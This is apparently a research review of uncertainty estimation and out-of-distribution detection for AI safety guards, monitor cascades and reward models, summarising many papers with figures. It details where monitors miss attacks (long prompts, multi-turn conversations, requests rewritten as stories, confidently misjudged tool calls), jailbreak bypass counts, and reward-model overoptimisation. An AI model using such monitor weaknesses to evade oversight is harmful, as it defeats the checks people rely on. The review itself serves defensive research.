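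Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) separate the two goals more sharply in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images, five for each combination of eight uncertainty methods and four tasks. The main task was to recognise which of four standard views of the fetus an image shows. The other three were to identify the scanner, the image type and the mother's body mass index group.

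The scanner networks were the best at detecting images from another hospital dataset and from African clinics with less advanced equipment, with almost every uncertainty method. The researchers then let the view classifier abstain based on each network's uncertainty, and measured its accuracy on the remaining images over all coverages. The view networks' uncertainty generally worked better for this than the scanner networks'. A scanner network is sensitive to noise and texture, which reveal a change of equipment but not necessarily a wrong answer. Likewise, a classifier that tells chats from tool calls could be an excellent novelty detector for a guard and still be little help in predicting which tool calls the guard misjudges.

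Wong and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to detect should depend on the purpose. A hospital needs to detect changes in the data if it wants to know when to retrain its model, but it needs to detect errors if it wants to refer doubtful cases to clinicians.

The same confusion can affect how researchers interpret tests on text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI. The paper counts both results as failures of out-of-distribution detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so many of the model's confident answers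 there may have been correct. Its confidence on QNLI is harder to justify, because that task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

Making a classifier less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also reduce its accuracy. Li and colleagues found that one such method, outlier exposure, lowered an image network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the classes it was trained on.

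### Right by accident

Counting errors has its own weakness, because some inputs have no correct label among the classifier's options. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" can't label a frog correctly. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, advise that a system's response to such an input shouldn't depend on getting a better estimate of the label. Missing labels are less of a problem for guards, whose two labels cover most new inputs. But if the written policy doesn't cover a case, even a careful reviewer can't look up the right verdict.

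A verdict can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose a guard labels a tool call unsafe because it contains the command "kill", which ends a running program. If that program runs a hospital alarm, the verdict is correct, but the guard may still pass a call that disables the alarm with a different command.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested for this kind of luck. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested the networks on 478 images that contained these marks, and again with the marks edited out, to see whether the diagnosis changed. Some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present. After the researchers discarded low-confidence predictions, these accidental successes made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on marked images, and an error-based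 test counts them in the monitor's favour.

In their results for one network on the breast images, Mahalanobis distance was better than maximum softmax probability at finding annotated images (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.56) but worse at finding wrong diagnoses (0.53 versus 0.66). Applying both filters in sequence discarded more predictions, but the remaining ones were more accurate and less affected by the marks.

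A varied set of labeled tool calls would expose the guard's reliance on "kill", since the guard would get many of them wrong. But this test works only for formats the developer has already collected. A format that appears after deployment has no error record yet, so a novelty score may be the only warning available. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) takes a stricter approach to predictions that are correct by accident. Its system discards a prediction if the internal features it should rest on are absent, however confident the output.

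A later paper that Guérin co-wrote supports using both kinds of check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their novelty check compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. Their error check compared the network's activations with those from its correct detections. The figures in the table are shares of all test images.

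| Test images | Network wrong | Errors caught by novelty check | Errors caught by error check | Correct results lost to novelty check | Correct results lost to error check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% | 66.6% | 9.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 18.4% | 8.5% |

On normal images, the error check caught about as many errors as the novelty check and discarded fewer than half as many correct results. With heavy noise, the error check missed almost all errors, while the novelty check rejected every image. The test favoured the novelty check somewhat, since fog and noise change the properties it measures. On moderately frosted images, the novelty check caught only 6.0 of the 38.6 percentage points of errors. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and applying the error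 check to the rest.

### Combining the two signals

A developer can combine both risks into a single loss instead of applying two filters with separate thresholds. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) assigns no loss to a correct answer on a familiar input, a loss of β to a wrong answer on a familiar input, and 1 − β to any answer on an unfamiliar input.

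When methods are scored this way, some apparent progress in OOD detection disappears. The researchers trained networks on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and tested them on nine unfamiliar image sets. The table gives results for one network design, with each threshold set to release 95% of the correct answers on familiar images.

| Score | Familiar errors released | Unfamiliar images released |
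|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| SIRC | 52% | 35% |

The energy score accepts fewer unfamiliar images than the softmax score does, but it accepts many more misclassified familiar images. Both differences improve its result on an ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) test, because the test counts accepting any familiar image as correct, even if the image was misclassified.

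SIRC is the combination that Xia and Bouganis propose. If p is the maximum softmax probability and s is a score that is higher for familiar activations, SIRC ranks inputs by

(1 − p) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

and withholds the highest values. The constants a and b come from familiar data. For ordinary inputs, the exponential is close to zero and the ranking follows p. For unfamiliar activations, it multiplies the doubt, 1 − p. But if p is 0.9999, even a hundredfold increase gives only 0.01, less than the value for a familiar input with p = 0.95.

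Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that avoids this problem. Let P_in be the distribution of familiar inputs and P_out the distribution of unfamiliar ones. Their cost is

(1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(answered wrongly) + c_in × P_in(withheld) + c_out × P_out(answered)

where c_in is the cost of withholding a familiar input and c_out the cost of answering an unfamiliar one. These constants can also reflect a limit on how often the classifier may abstain.

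For a single input x, answering contributes (1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(x) × (1 − p) + c_out × P_out(x) to the cost, where p is now the true probability of the most likely class among familiar inputs. Abstaining contributes c_in × P_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

The *density ratio*, P_out(x)/P_in(x), measures how much more common the input is among unfamiliar data than familiar data. If c_out is zero, only confidence matters and the rule becomes Chow's. If c_in and c_out sum to 1, only the density ratio matters. *SCOD* (2024) also finds that the best rule adds the two quantities with fixed weights, and that SIRC is therefore suboptimal.

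Suppose c_in and c_out are both 0.1, so wrong answers on familiar inputs have a weight of 0.8. The guard should abstain when the sum in the table exceeds 0.1. The inputs and numbers are invented.

| Input | p | Density ratio | Sum | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat question about mixing cleaning products | 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.064 + 0.010 = 0.074 | Answer |
| Tool call that forwards an English email | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.064 + 0.060 = 0.124 | Abstain |
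| Tool call that saves a cake recipe | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.008 + 0.060 = 0.068 | Answer |

For the email, each term alone is below 0.1, so a guard that used only one of them would wrongly answer. The email has the same confidence as the chat question and the same density ratio as the recipe, so no threshold on either quantity alone gets all three decisions right.

The rule penalizes every answer on an unfamiliar input, even a correct one. That makes more sense for a photograph of an unknown animal than for a tool call. If the guard were right on 60% of unfamiliar tool calls and only wrong verdicts did harm, the email's second term would fall from 0.060 to 0.024. The sum would then be 0.088, so the guard should answer rather than abstain.

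High confidence can even be a sign of unfamiliarity. Suppose a guard sorts harmful texts into fraud and weapons because its training data contained no gambling. A new text is 90% likely to be about gambling, 9% fraud and 1% weapons. If the guard has learned only the relative chances of fraud and weapons, it gives "fraud" a probability of 0.90. A familiar text that is 60% likely to be about fraud and 40% likely to be about weapons gets 0.60. As the confidence threshold rises, the guard would therefore abstain on the familiar text first.

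Nobody knows P_out in advance. A developer can substitute an existing novelty score for the density ratio, or collect unlabelled inputs after deployment and train a classifier to tell them from the training data. The second method needs a correction because deployed traffic also contains familiar inputs. If 90% of traffic is familiar and a text is 1.5 times as common in traffic as in the training data, its density ratio is (1.5 − 0.9)/0.1, or 6.

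Narasimhan and colleagues tested both options on images. They plotted combined risk against the share of inputs withheld and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, maximum softmax probability scored 0.32, SIRC 0.27 and the additive rule 0.20. All three used only familiar training data, and SIRC and the additive rule used the same novelty score. That novelty score worked poorly with textures as the unfamiliar images, and the additive rule scored 0.46, compared with 0.35 for softmax and 0.36 for SIRC. The additive rule is optimal only with the true density ratio, and SIRC loses less when the novelty score is bad because it stays closer to the softmax ranking.

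Neither paper tested guards or reward models. A guard's softmax could supply p. For a reward model, p could be the Bradley-Terry probability for a pair of responses, with a density ratio for the pair.

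## Can safety monitors hand their doubtful cases to a stronger judge?

Researchers working on text guards have mostly handled doubtful verdicts another way, by consulting a second model. That model can either estimate whether the guard's verdict is right or judge the text itself. Running a strong model on every message is expensive, so most systems consult it on only some messages, and how they choose those messages matters a lot.

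### Predicting whether a verdict is right

*CorrectGuard*, published by three Microsoft researchers in October 2026, is meant for companies that aren't allowed to read their customers' messages. Such a company can see that its guard answered "safe" but can't check the answer. The paper proposes a *correctness model*, which receives the text and the guard's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. It learns from labelled public datasets and then runs on private messages that no person reads.

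To simulate a new kind of traffic, the researchers held out each of 13 datasets in turn and trained the correctness model on the other 12. The datasets contain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in documents, attempts to extract information and ordinary requests, with up to 6,000 texts from each. The correctness models included GPT-5.4, a large general-purpose model, with ten labelled examples in its prompt, and a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. The cheapest was a small network that read only an embedding of the text. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, and its last two columns show how often the correctness model was right about the guard's verdict.

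| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Best GPT-5.4 version | Fine-tuned Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 59% | 10% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 46% | 7% | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 69% | 49% | 6% | 83% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate correctness model for every guard. But with only two labels, judging that a "safe" verdict is wrong is the same as judging that the text is unsafe. A company could reverse every verdict GPT-5.4 rejects, which would raise a guard's accuracy from 58% to 84%. The paper compares using GPT-5.4 to check verdicts with trusting every verdict, but not with having GPT-5.4 judge the texts directly. Much of the gain may therefore only show that GPT-5.4 is a better guard than Granite Guardian, and a company that can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every message would have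 little need for the smaller guard.

To support abstention, a correctness model has to rank the verdicts. The GPT-5.4 interface returned no probabilities to rank them by, so the abstention results come from the smaller models. The researchers pooled the verdicts on all the held-out datasets and released those with the highest scores first. Without any ranking, the AURC equals the guard's error rate on the pool, which was 0.33 to 0.44. The best ranking for each guard lowered it to between 0.17 and 0.22. If at most 10% of the released verdicts could be wrong, the best rankings allowed 23.8% to 36.1% of the pool to be released. Raising the limit to 15% increased this to between 37.5% and 52.0%.

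The embedding network did surprisingly well for how little compute it needs, and had the best AURC for Granite Guardian. Some companies don't let even a model read the messages, so the researchers also tried a version that received only a noisy binary fingerprint of the embedding. At 10% risk, this version kept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guards'.

### Why those coverage figures are optimistic

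The researchers used the test data's labels to choose each threshold, releasing as many verdicts as possible while keeping no more than 10% of them wrong. A company facing a new kind of message has no such labels. It can't rely on the correctness model's probabilities either, because even the best-calibrated pairing, Phi-4 judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard, had a calibration error of about 21%. The researchers advise developers to choose thresholds from measured risk-coverage curves, but those curves also require labels, and in the setting they describe nobody is allowed to read the messages to label them. A fairer test would set the threshold on twelve datasets and measure the error rate on the thirteenth.

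Pooling the datasets may also inflate some models' rankings. About 6,000 of the 46,500 texts are ordinary requests from a single dataset, OpenOrca, and these guards seldom flag harmless texts. A model could achieve over a third of the 36.1% coverage by doing little more than recognising such requests. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that reached 36.1% when judging Qwen3Guard had an average AUROC of only 0.65 within the datasets, compared with 0.73 for Phi-4. Qwen2.5 may have been better at telling easy datasets from hard ones than at finding the errors within each.

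Hu's tests of general-purpose models as moderators give mixed evidence on how much pooling the benchmarks matters. Ranking the verdicts within each benchmark instead of across the pool changed four models' error rates at 50% coverage by at most 1.3 percentage points. But putting the benchmarks' scores on a common scale before pooling raised the error rate for three of the four, including the best model, whose rate rose from 4.4% to 11.2%.

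Hu ranked the verdicts by the moderators' own confidence. The most confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 13.6% for a random half. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 33% and 46%. *CorrectGuard*'s curves don't include this confidence baseline, even though all three guards have open weights, so it's unclear how much a separate correctness model adds beyond the guards' own confidence.

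The 10% limit also gives missed attacks and blocked harmless queries equal weight. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to turn a general-purpose model into a guard while measuring the two errors separately. The method defines risk as the share of attacks missed and searches for the system prompt that lets through the most harmless queries while keeping that risk below a set limit. It certifies the limit with a statistical test, which gives a company a bound on missed attacks that a pooled error rate can't provide, as long as later attacks resemble the ones in the test.

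### Whether the stronger model would do better

A verdict that is probably wrong isn't always worth passing on, because the stronger model may make the same mistake. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with two sizes of Llama Guard 3. On the WildGuardMix test set, the 1-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 67% and the 8-billion-parameter model 71%. A perfect router, which used the larger model only when the smaller one was wrong and the larger one right, would have reached 81% while using the larger model on 5% of the cases. The combination scores higher than the larger model alone because the smaller one is sometimes right where the larger one is wrong.

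The usual rule is to send a case to the larger guard when the smaller one's confidence is low, here below about 89%. Lee and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict which cases the larger guard would correct. The network takes the smaller guard's last internal activation as input, so it adds little computation. The researchers scored both methods by F1, counting a case as positive if the larger guard would correct it. The trained network averaged 0.50 over six datasets and the confidence rule 0.35. The network scored higher on three of the four datasets from outside its training collection. The exception was OpenAI's moderation data, where the confidence rule scored 0.42 and the network 0.35.

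Temperature scaling made the confidence rule worse, with an average of 0.17. Because the probabilities were flatter, the same threshold probably sent many more cases to the larger guard. Lee and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated small model's confidence doesn't show whether the larger model would get a case right. A larger model also won't settle a case on which labellers disagree, like the poisoning scene in a crime novel.

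A weak first stage can also escalate so many cases that the system loses most of its savings in computation. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a guard of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion and escalates cases when the smaller guard's confidence is too low. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, it escalated 43% of prompts and 35% of responses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 improved the F1 score from 77% to 81% on prompts and from 65% to 70% on responses, but sent about 60% of all prompts and responses to the larger guard.

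### Probes that call a language model

Activation probes need much less computation than even a small guard model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training texts were synthetic, and the six test sets came from other sources, including medical notes and tool use. The probes used about a millionth as much computation as the language-model monitors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

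Their cascade ranks all cases by probe score, sends those closest to the median to a language model and averages the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as running that model on everything. For the same performance, cascades generally needed a third to a half as much compute as the language model alone. Adding the probe improved several weaker monitors, apparently because probes and language models make different mistakes, but it didn't improve the strongest one, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

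Selecting cases by the median score depends on the makeup of the test data. Half of the cases in each test set were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the classes. In ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are rare, the median message is clearly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues expect a deployed probe to flag high-stakes cases for further processing, and they don't recommend the median rule for that setting.

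The Gemini cascade from Kramár and colleagues uses two thresholds instead. The probe allows inputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest. A developer can set the thresholds by starting with the language model judging every input, then moving inputs to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range. Suppose letting the probe allow the 1,000 lowest-scoring inputs would add two errors, and letting it flag the 100 highest-scoring ones would add one. The low end adds 0.002 errors per language model call saved and the high end adds 0.01, so the developer moves the low-end inputs first. Some of these moves reduce errors, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

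The researchers used the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares their chosen probe, which they trained without long prompts, with the simple probe that averages over all tokens and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor.

| Test inputs | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
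| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because harmless text diluted the signal. If ten tokens in a thousand score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks safe. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which would be 5 here if the ten tokens are adjacent. It handled long prompts well without being trained on them, but it still missed about twice as many attacks as Flash in multi-turn conversations and requests rewritten as stories.

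Combining the probe with Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The lower overall error mentioned earlier is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it is a poor measure of misses. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers tried a range of thresholds on the test data.

### Flagged inputs and uncertain inputs

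Google's cascade escalates inputs that get intermediate scores from the probe. Anthropic's escalates every input the probe flags as suspicious, including those it scores as almost certainly harmful. The table compares the two for a monitor with thresholds at 10% and 90%. Two of the inputs come from the earlier ten-case example.

| Input | Probability of harm | Escalating uncertain inputs | Escalating flagged inputs |
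|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that drops a customer table | 4% | Allow | Allow |
| Question about lock-picking | 40% | Ask second model | Ask second model |
| Poisoning scene for a crime novel | 91% | Block | Ask second model |

Escalating flagged inputs gives the second model a chance to clear the crime novel. But the tool call still gets through, because the monitor scores it as clearly safe. If a fifth of harmful inputs score below the lower threshold, no second model can raise the share caught above 80%. If the second model also wrongly clears a tenth of the harmful inputs it receives, the cascade catches only 72% of harmful inputs. Claude Code's two-stage monitor showed the same pattern.

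A developer can compensate by making the first stage flag more exchanges, since a false alarm there uses some computation but doesn't block a user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to protect Claude against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the final version, a linear probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the probe still affects the final score for those exchanges.

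The table compares four versions. A serious bypass is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
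| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe cascade needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier and still refuses only one request in 2,000. The evidence for this reduction in computation is strong, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few bypasses. They found one in 198,000 attempts, and at the two-classifier cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so the result doesn't show that the probe version is safer. It does suggest that replacing the first classifier with a probe that needs very little computation didn't make the cascade obviously less robust. The testers also attacked a narrow set of topics that the classifiers had trained on, so the result is a poor guide to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

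*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) makes escalation one of the guard's possible answers. At each step an agent takes, the guard chooses whether to execute the action, ask a person or refuse. The operator can move the threshold between executing and asking, but the guard always refuses when refusal is its most probable answer. A guard trained to choose when to ask may ask at better moments than one with a threshold added later. But it will still execute the table-dropping call without asking if it confidently classifies the call as routine maintenance.

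To catch such a call, a system needs a signal other than the first monitor's output. A novelty score could send unfamiliar formats to the second model even when the monitor is confident. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do, so it is useful to combine them. But their production system runs the classifier only after the probe raises an alarm, so the classifier can't correct the probe's confident misses.

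### Reviewing 10 million messages

Suppose a service handles 10 million messages, one in 10,000 of which is harmful, and its monitor defers 2% of all messages to a stronger judge. Even if the monitor defers all 1,000 harmful messages, they make up only one in 200 of the 200,000 messages the judge reviews. In general, the harmful share of deferred cases can't exceed the harmful share of all traffic divided by the deferral rate.

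At one minute each, the reviews would take over 3,300 hours. People who see 199 harmless messages for every harmful one are also likely to become careless, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did over a long session.

A stronger model can reduce this load by screening the deferred messages before people review them. Suppose the monitor defers 500 of the harmful messages, and the stronger model flags 90% of those and 1% of the deferred harmless ones. Human reviewers then receive 450 harmful and 1,995 harmless messages, which take about 41 hours to review. Nearly one in five of the messages they review is harmful, but more than half of all harmful messages never reach them.

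The mix of errors also differs from that in the benchmarks. If GPT-OSS-Safeguard's average error rates from *CorrectGuard* held for these messages, it would miss about 490 harmful ones and flag 600,000 harmless ones. Nearly all of its errors would be false alarms, so a correctness model could score very well by detecting them, even if it detected none of the misses. A guard that called every message safe would have an error rate of only 0.01%.

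Misses are also hard to find afterwards. If the monitor confidently allowed the 500 harmful messages it didn't defer, they are scattered among 9.8 million others. A random sample of 10,000 allowed messages would contain about 0.5 harmful messages on average.

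## Can reward models tell when their scores are unreliable?

A developer can also send a reward model's doubtful cases to a stronger judge, but has to identify them first. A reward model's score for a single response doesn't include a confidence estimate. For a pair of responses, the larger of the two Bradley-Terry probabilities serves as the model's confidence in its ranking.

### Translated and scrambled text

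LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested whether this confidence remains reliable on unfamiliar text. They used a small open reward model from OpenAssistant and pairs of English summaries like those in its training data. They machine-translated the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column of the table shows how well an energy score, computed by treating the two responses' reward scores as logits, distinguished the translated pairs from the English ones.

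| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so translating the responses removed almost a third of the model's advantage over chance. Translating the prompts had a much smaller effect, and even prompts made of random words lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This reward model's scores apparently depended mostly on the response, whereas the Llama Guard models' outputs had depended mostly on the prompt.

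The researchers also scrambled the English texts by inserting, deleting or replacing a growing share of the words. When they changed a few words in the responses (near-OOD), accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. When they changed most of the words (far-OOD), confidence fell too, and the calibration error was lower than on ordinary text. Confidence may fall because two strings of random words get similar scores, which puts the probability near one half. Overconfidence was worst on near-OOD responses, unlike in the image networks that become more confident far from their training data. Accuracy on far-OOD responses is hard to interpret, though, because it's unclear whether one scrambled summary is still better than the other.

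The energy score was a weak detector. A threshold that caught 95% of the translated pairs would also have flagged 60% to 72% of the English ones. A simple language-identification program would do far better on this test, but it would miss other kinds of unfamiliar text.

### Scores without a fixed level

The way reward models are trained may explain part of this weakness. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the training loss, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

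Suppose two reward models are trained on the same data, and one scores a pair of responses 3 and 1 while the other scores them 13 and 11. Both give the first response a probability of 0.88 of being better. A developer who measured uncertainty by the spread of scores across models would find a standard deviation of 7.1 for each response and conclude that the models strongly disagree, even though they agree completely about the comparison. The energy of the pair is −3.1 for the first model and −13.1 for the second, so a threshold at −8 would mark the pair as novel for the first and familiar for the second. Within a single model, the level of the scores may still happen to vary with familiarity, which would explain why the energy score beat chance, but the loss doesn't enforce this relationship.

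*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty about a single score as ill-defined when the reward model has learned only from preferences. Even infinitely many preference pairs wouldn't determine the score's absolute level.

The level also affects how developers combine several reward models. Suppose model A scores two responses 3 and 1, while model B scores them 11 and 13. A cautious rule that takes the lower score for each response would use only A's scores. If B's level were 20 points lower, its scores would be −9 and −7, and the rule would use only B's. Averaging avoids this problem for responses to the same prompt, because a change in one model's level shifts both averages equally.

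Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the level by adding a small penalty to the loss:

η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and η a small constant. The squared sum is 576 for scores of (13, 11), 16 for (3, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). All three have the same margin, so training moves the scores toward (1, −1). *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

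However, the penalty applies only to the training pairs, so the level of the scores on a new prompt still depends on how the network generalises. Centring also removes information about absolute quality, because the scores average zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. A developer who needs a meaningful level can train on ratings of individual responses, such as how toxic each one is, but good ratings are scarcer than preferences. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a *preference model*, which reads both responses together and outputs only their difference in score.

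### Estimating the uncertainty

The most common method is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained from different random starting points. The standard deviation of the models' scores is the uncertainty estimate. To save computation, one version in *RewardUQ* trains 20 small networks on top of a single frozen language model. A penalty keeps each network close to its own random starting weights so that the networks stay different. Another version trains eight *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change every layer of the language model. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one trained model repeatedly with random parts of its last activation vector switched off.

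A *Laplace approximation* needs only one model. In the version *RewardUQ* tests, the score is θᵀz, where z is the language model's activation vector for the prompt and response and θ is a vector of learned weights. The method treats θ as uncertain, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its trained value. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing θ would make the training loss much worse. The uncertainty of a score is

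u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, w is larger for pairs with close scores, and λ sets how strongly the weights are assumed to be near zero before training. (*RewardUQ* drops w to save computation.) If the training pairs differ a lot along the first of two coordinates and little along the second, H might have 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The activation (4, 0) would then have an uncertainty of 0.2, and (4, 1000) would have one of 500. The linear probe from earlier gave both activations the same probability.

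The undetermined level also appears in this formula. If the second coordinate describes only the prompt, such as its topic, it has the same value for both responses, so their difference in that coordinate is zero. The training pairs then add nothing to that entry of H, no matter how many prompts on the topic they include. This coordinate can make a single score look very uncertain, even though it cancels out of every comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

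A *mean-variance head* outputs an expected score and a variance for each response. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement among labellers. It's a poor way to detect unfamiliar text because the network learns it from the same limited data as the score, so it may be equally wrong there.

Xu and colleagues use a *spectral-normalised Gaussian process*. Their preference model first turns the prompt and both responses into one activation vector, h. A fixed layer then computes a large number of random cosine waves of h, written φ(h), and a learned weighted sum of these gives the raw margin, g. After training, one more pass over the training data records which combinations of the waves occurred. This produces a matrix Σ, which plays the role of H⁻¹ above, and the model computes

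u = √(1 + λ φ(h)ᵀ Σ φ(h))

where λ is now a scaling factor. The output is g/u. For a raw margin of 4, the probability that the first response is better is 0.98 when u is 1.05 and 0.93 when u is 1.5. Spectral normalisation limits how much certain layers can stretch their inputs, with the aim of keeping distances between activations meaningful. The method still fails if the network maps a strange pair to the same activations as a familiar one. Its main attraction is cost, since it needs one model and one pass per pair.

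*RewardUQ* compared the two ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation on language models of up to 32 billion parameters (up to 4 billion for LoRA and dropout). The researchers trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs. They put an interval around each response's score and counted a ranking of two responses as confident if their intervals didn't overlap. Their main measure rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident wrong ones.

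The Laplace approximation was best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models gained less than expected, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The study didn't use the reward models to train language models, so it doesn't show how the estimates behave once a model learns to produce high-scoring text.

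### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. To test whether they do, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy for each task, which gave 25 per task and size. On familiar test data, the 25 were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

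When two reward models from different pretrained copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for chatbot replies. Models from the same copy agreed more often, and they tended to rate each other's top choices too highly compared with models from other copies. Accordingly, ensembles built from different copies were better at preventing overoptimisation than ensembles that varied only the later training, and both did better than a single reward model. Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* are of the weaker kind, because their members all share one pretrained model.

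Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors. In one example, a single member gave a good score to an off-topic reply, and the other members' scores corrected the error. In another, every member gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. When the researchers trained language models against the ensembles, summaries became too short if the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy if it was for quality, and chatbots overused formulaic layouts. The spread of the ensemble's scores doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. If most labellers preferred longer replies, all the members will have learned to prefer them too, and greater agreement will only reflect that shared preference.

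Large disagreements can also be misleading. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured reward models on the same data and had them score a factual answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely. But because these are scores for a single response, some of the variation may come from each model's overall score level, which training leaves undetermined, rather than from real disagreement.

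### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

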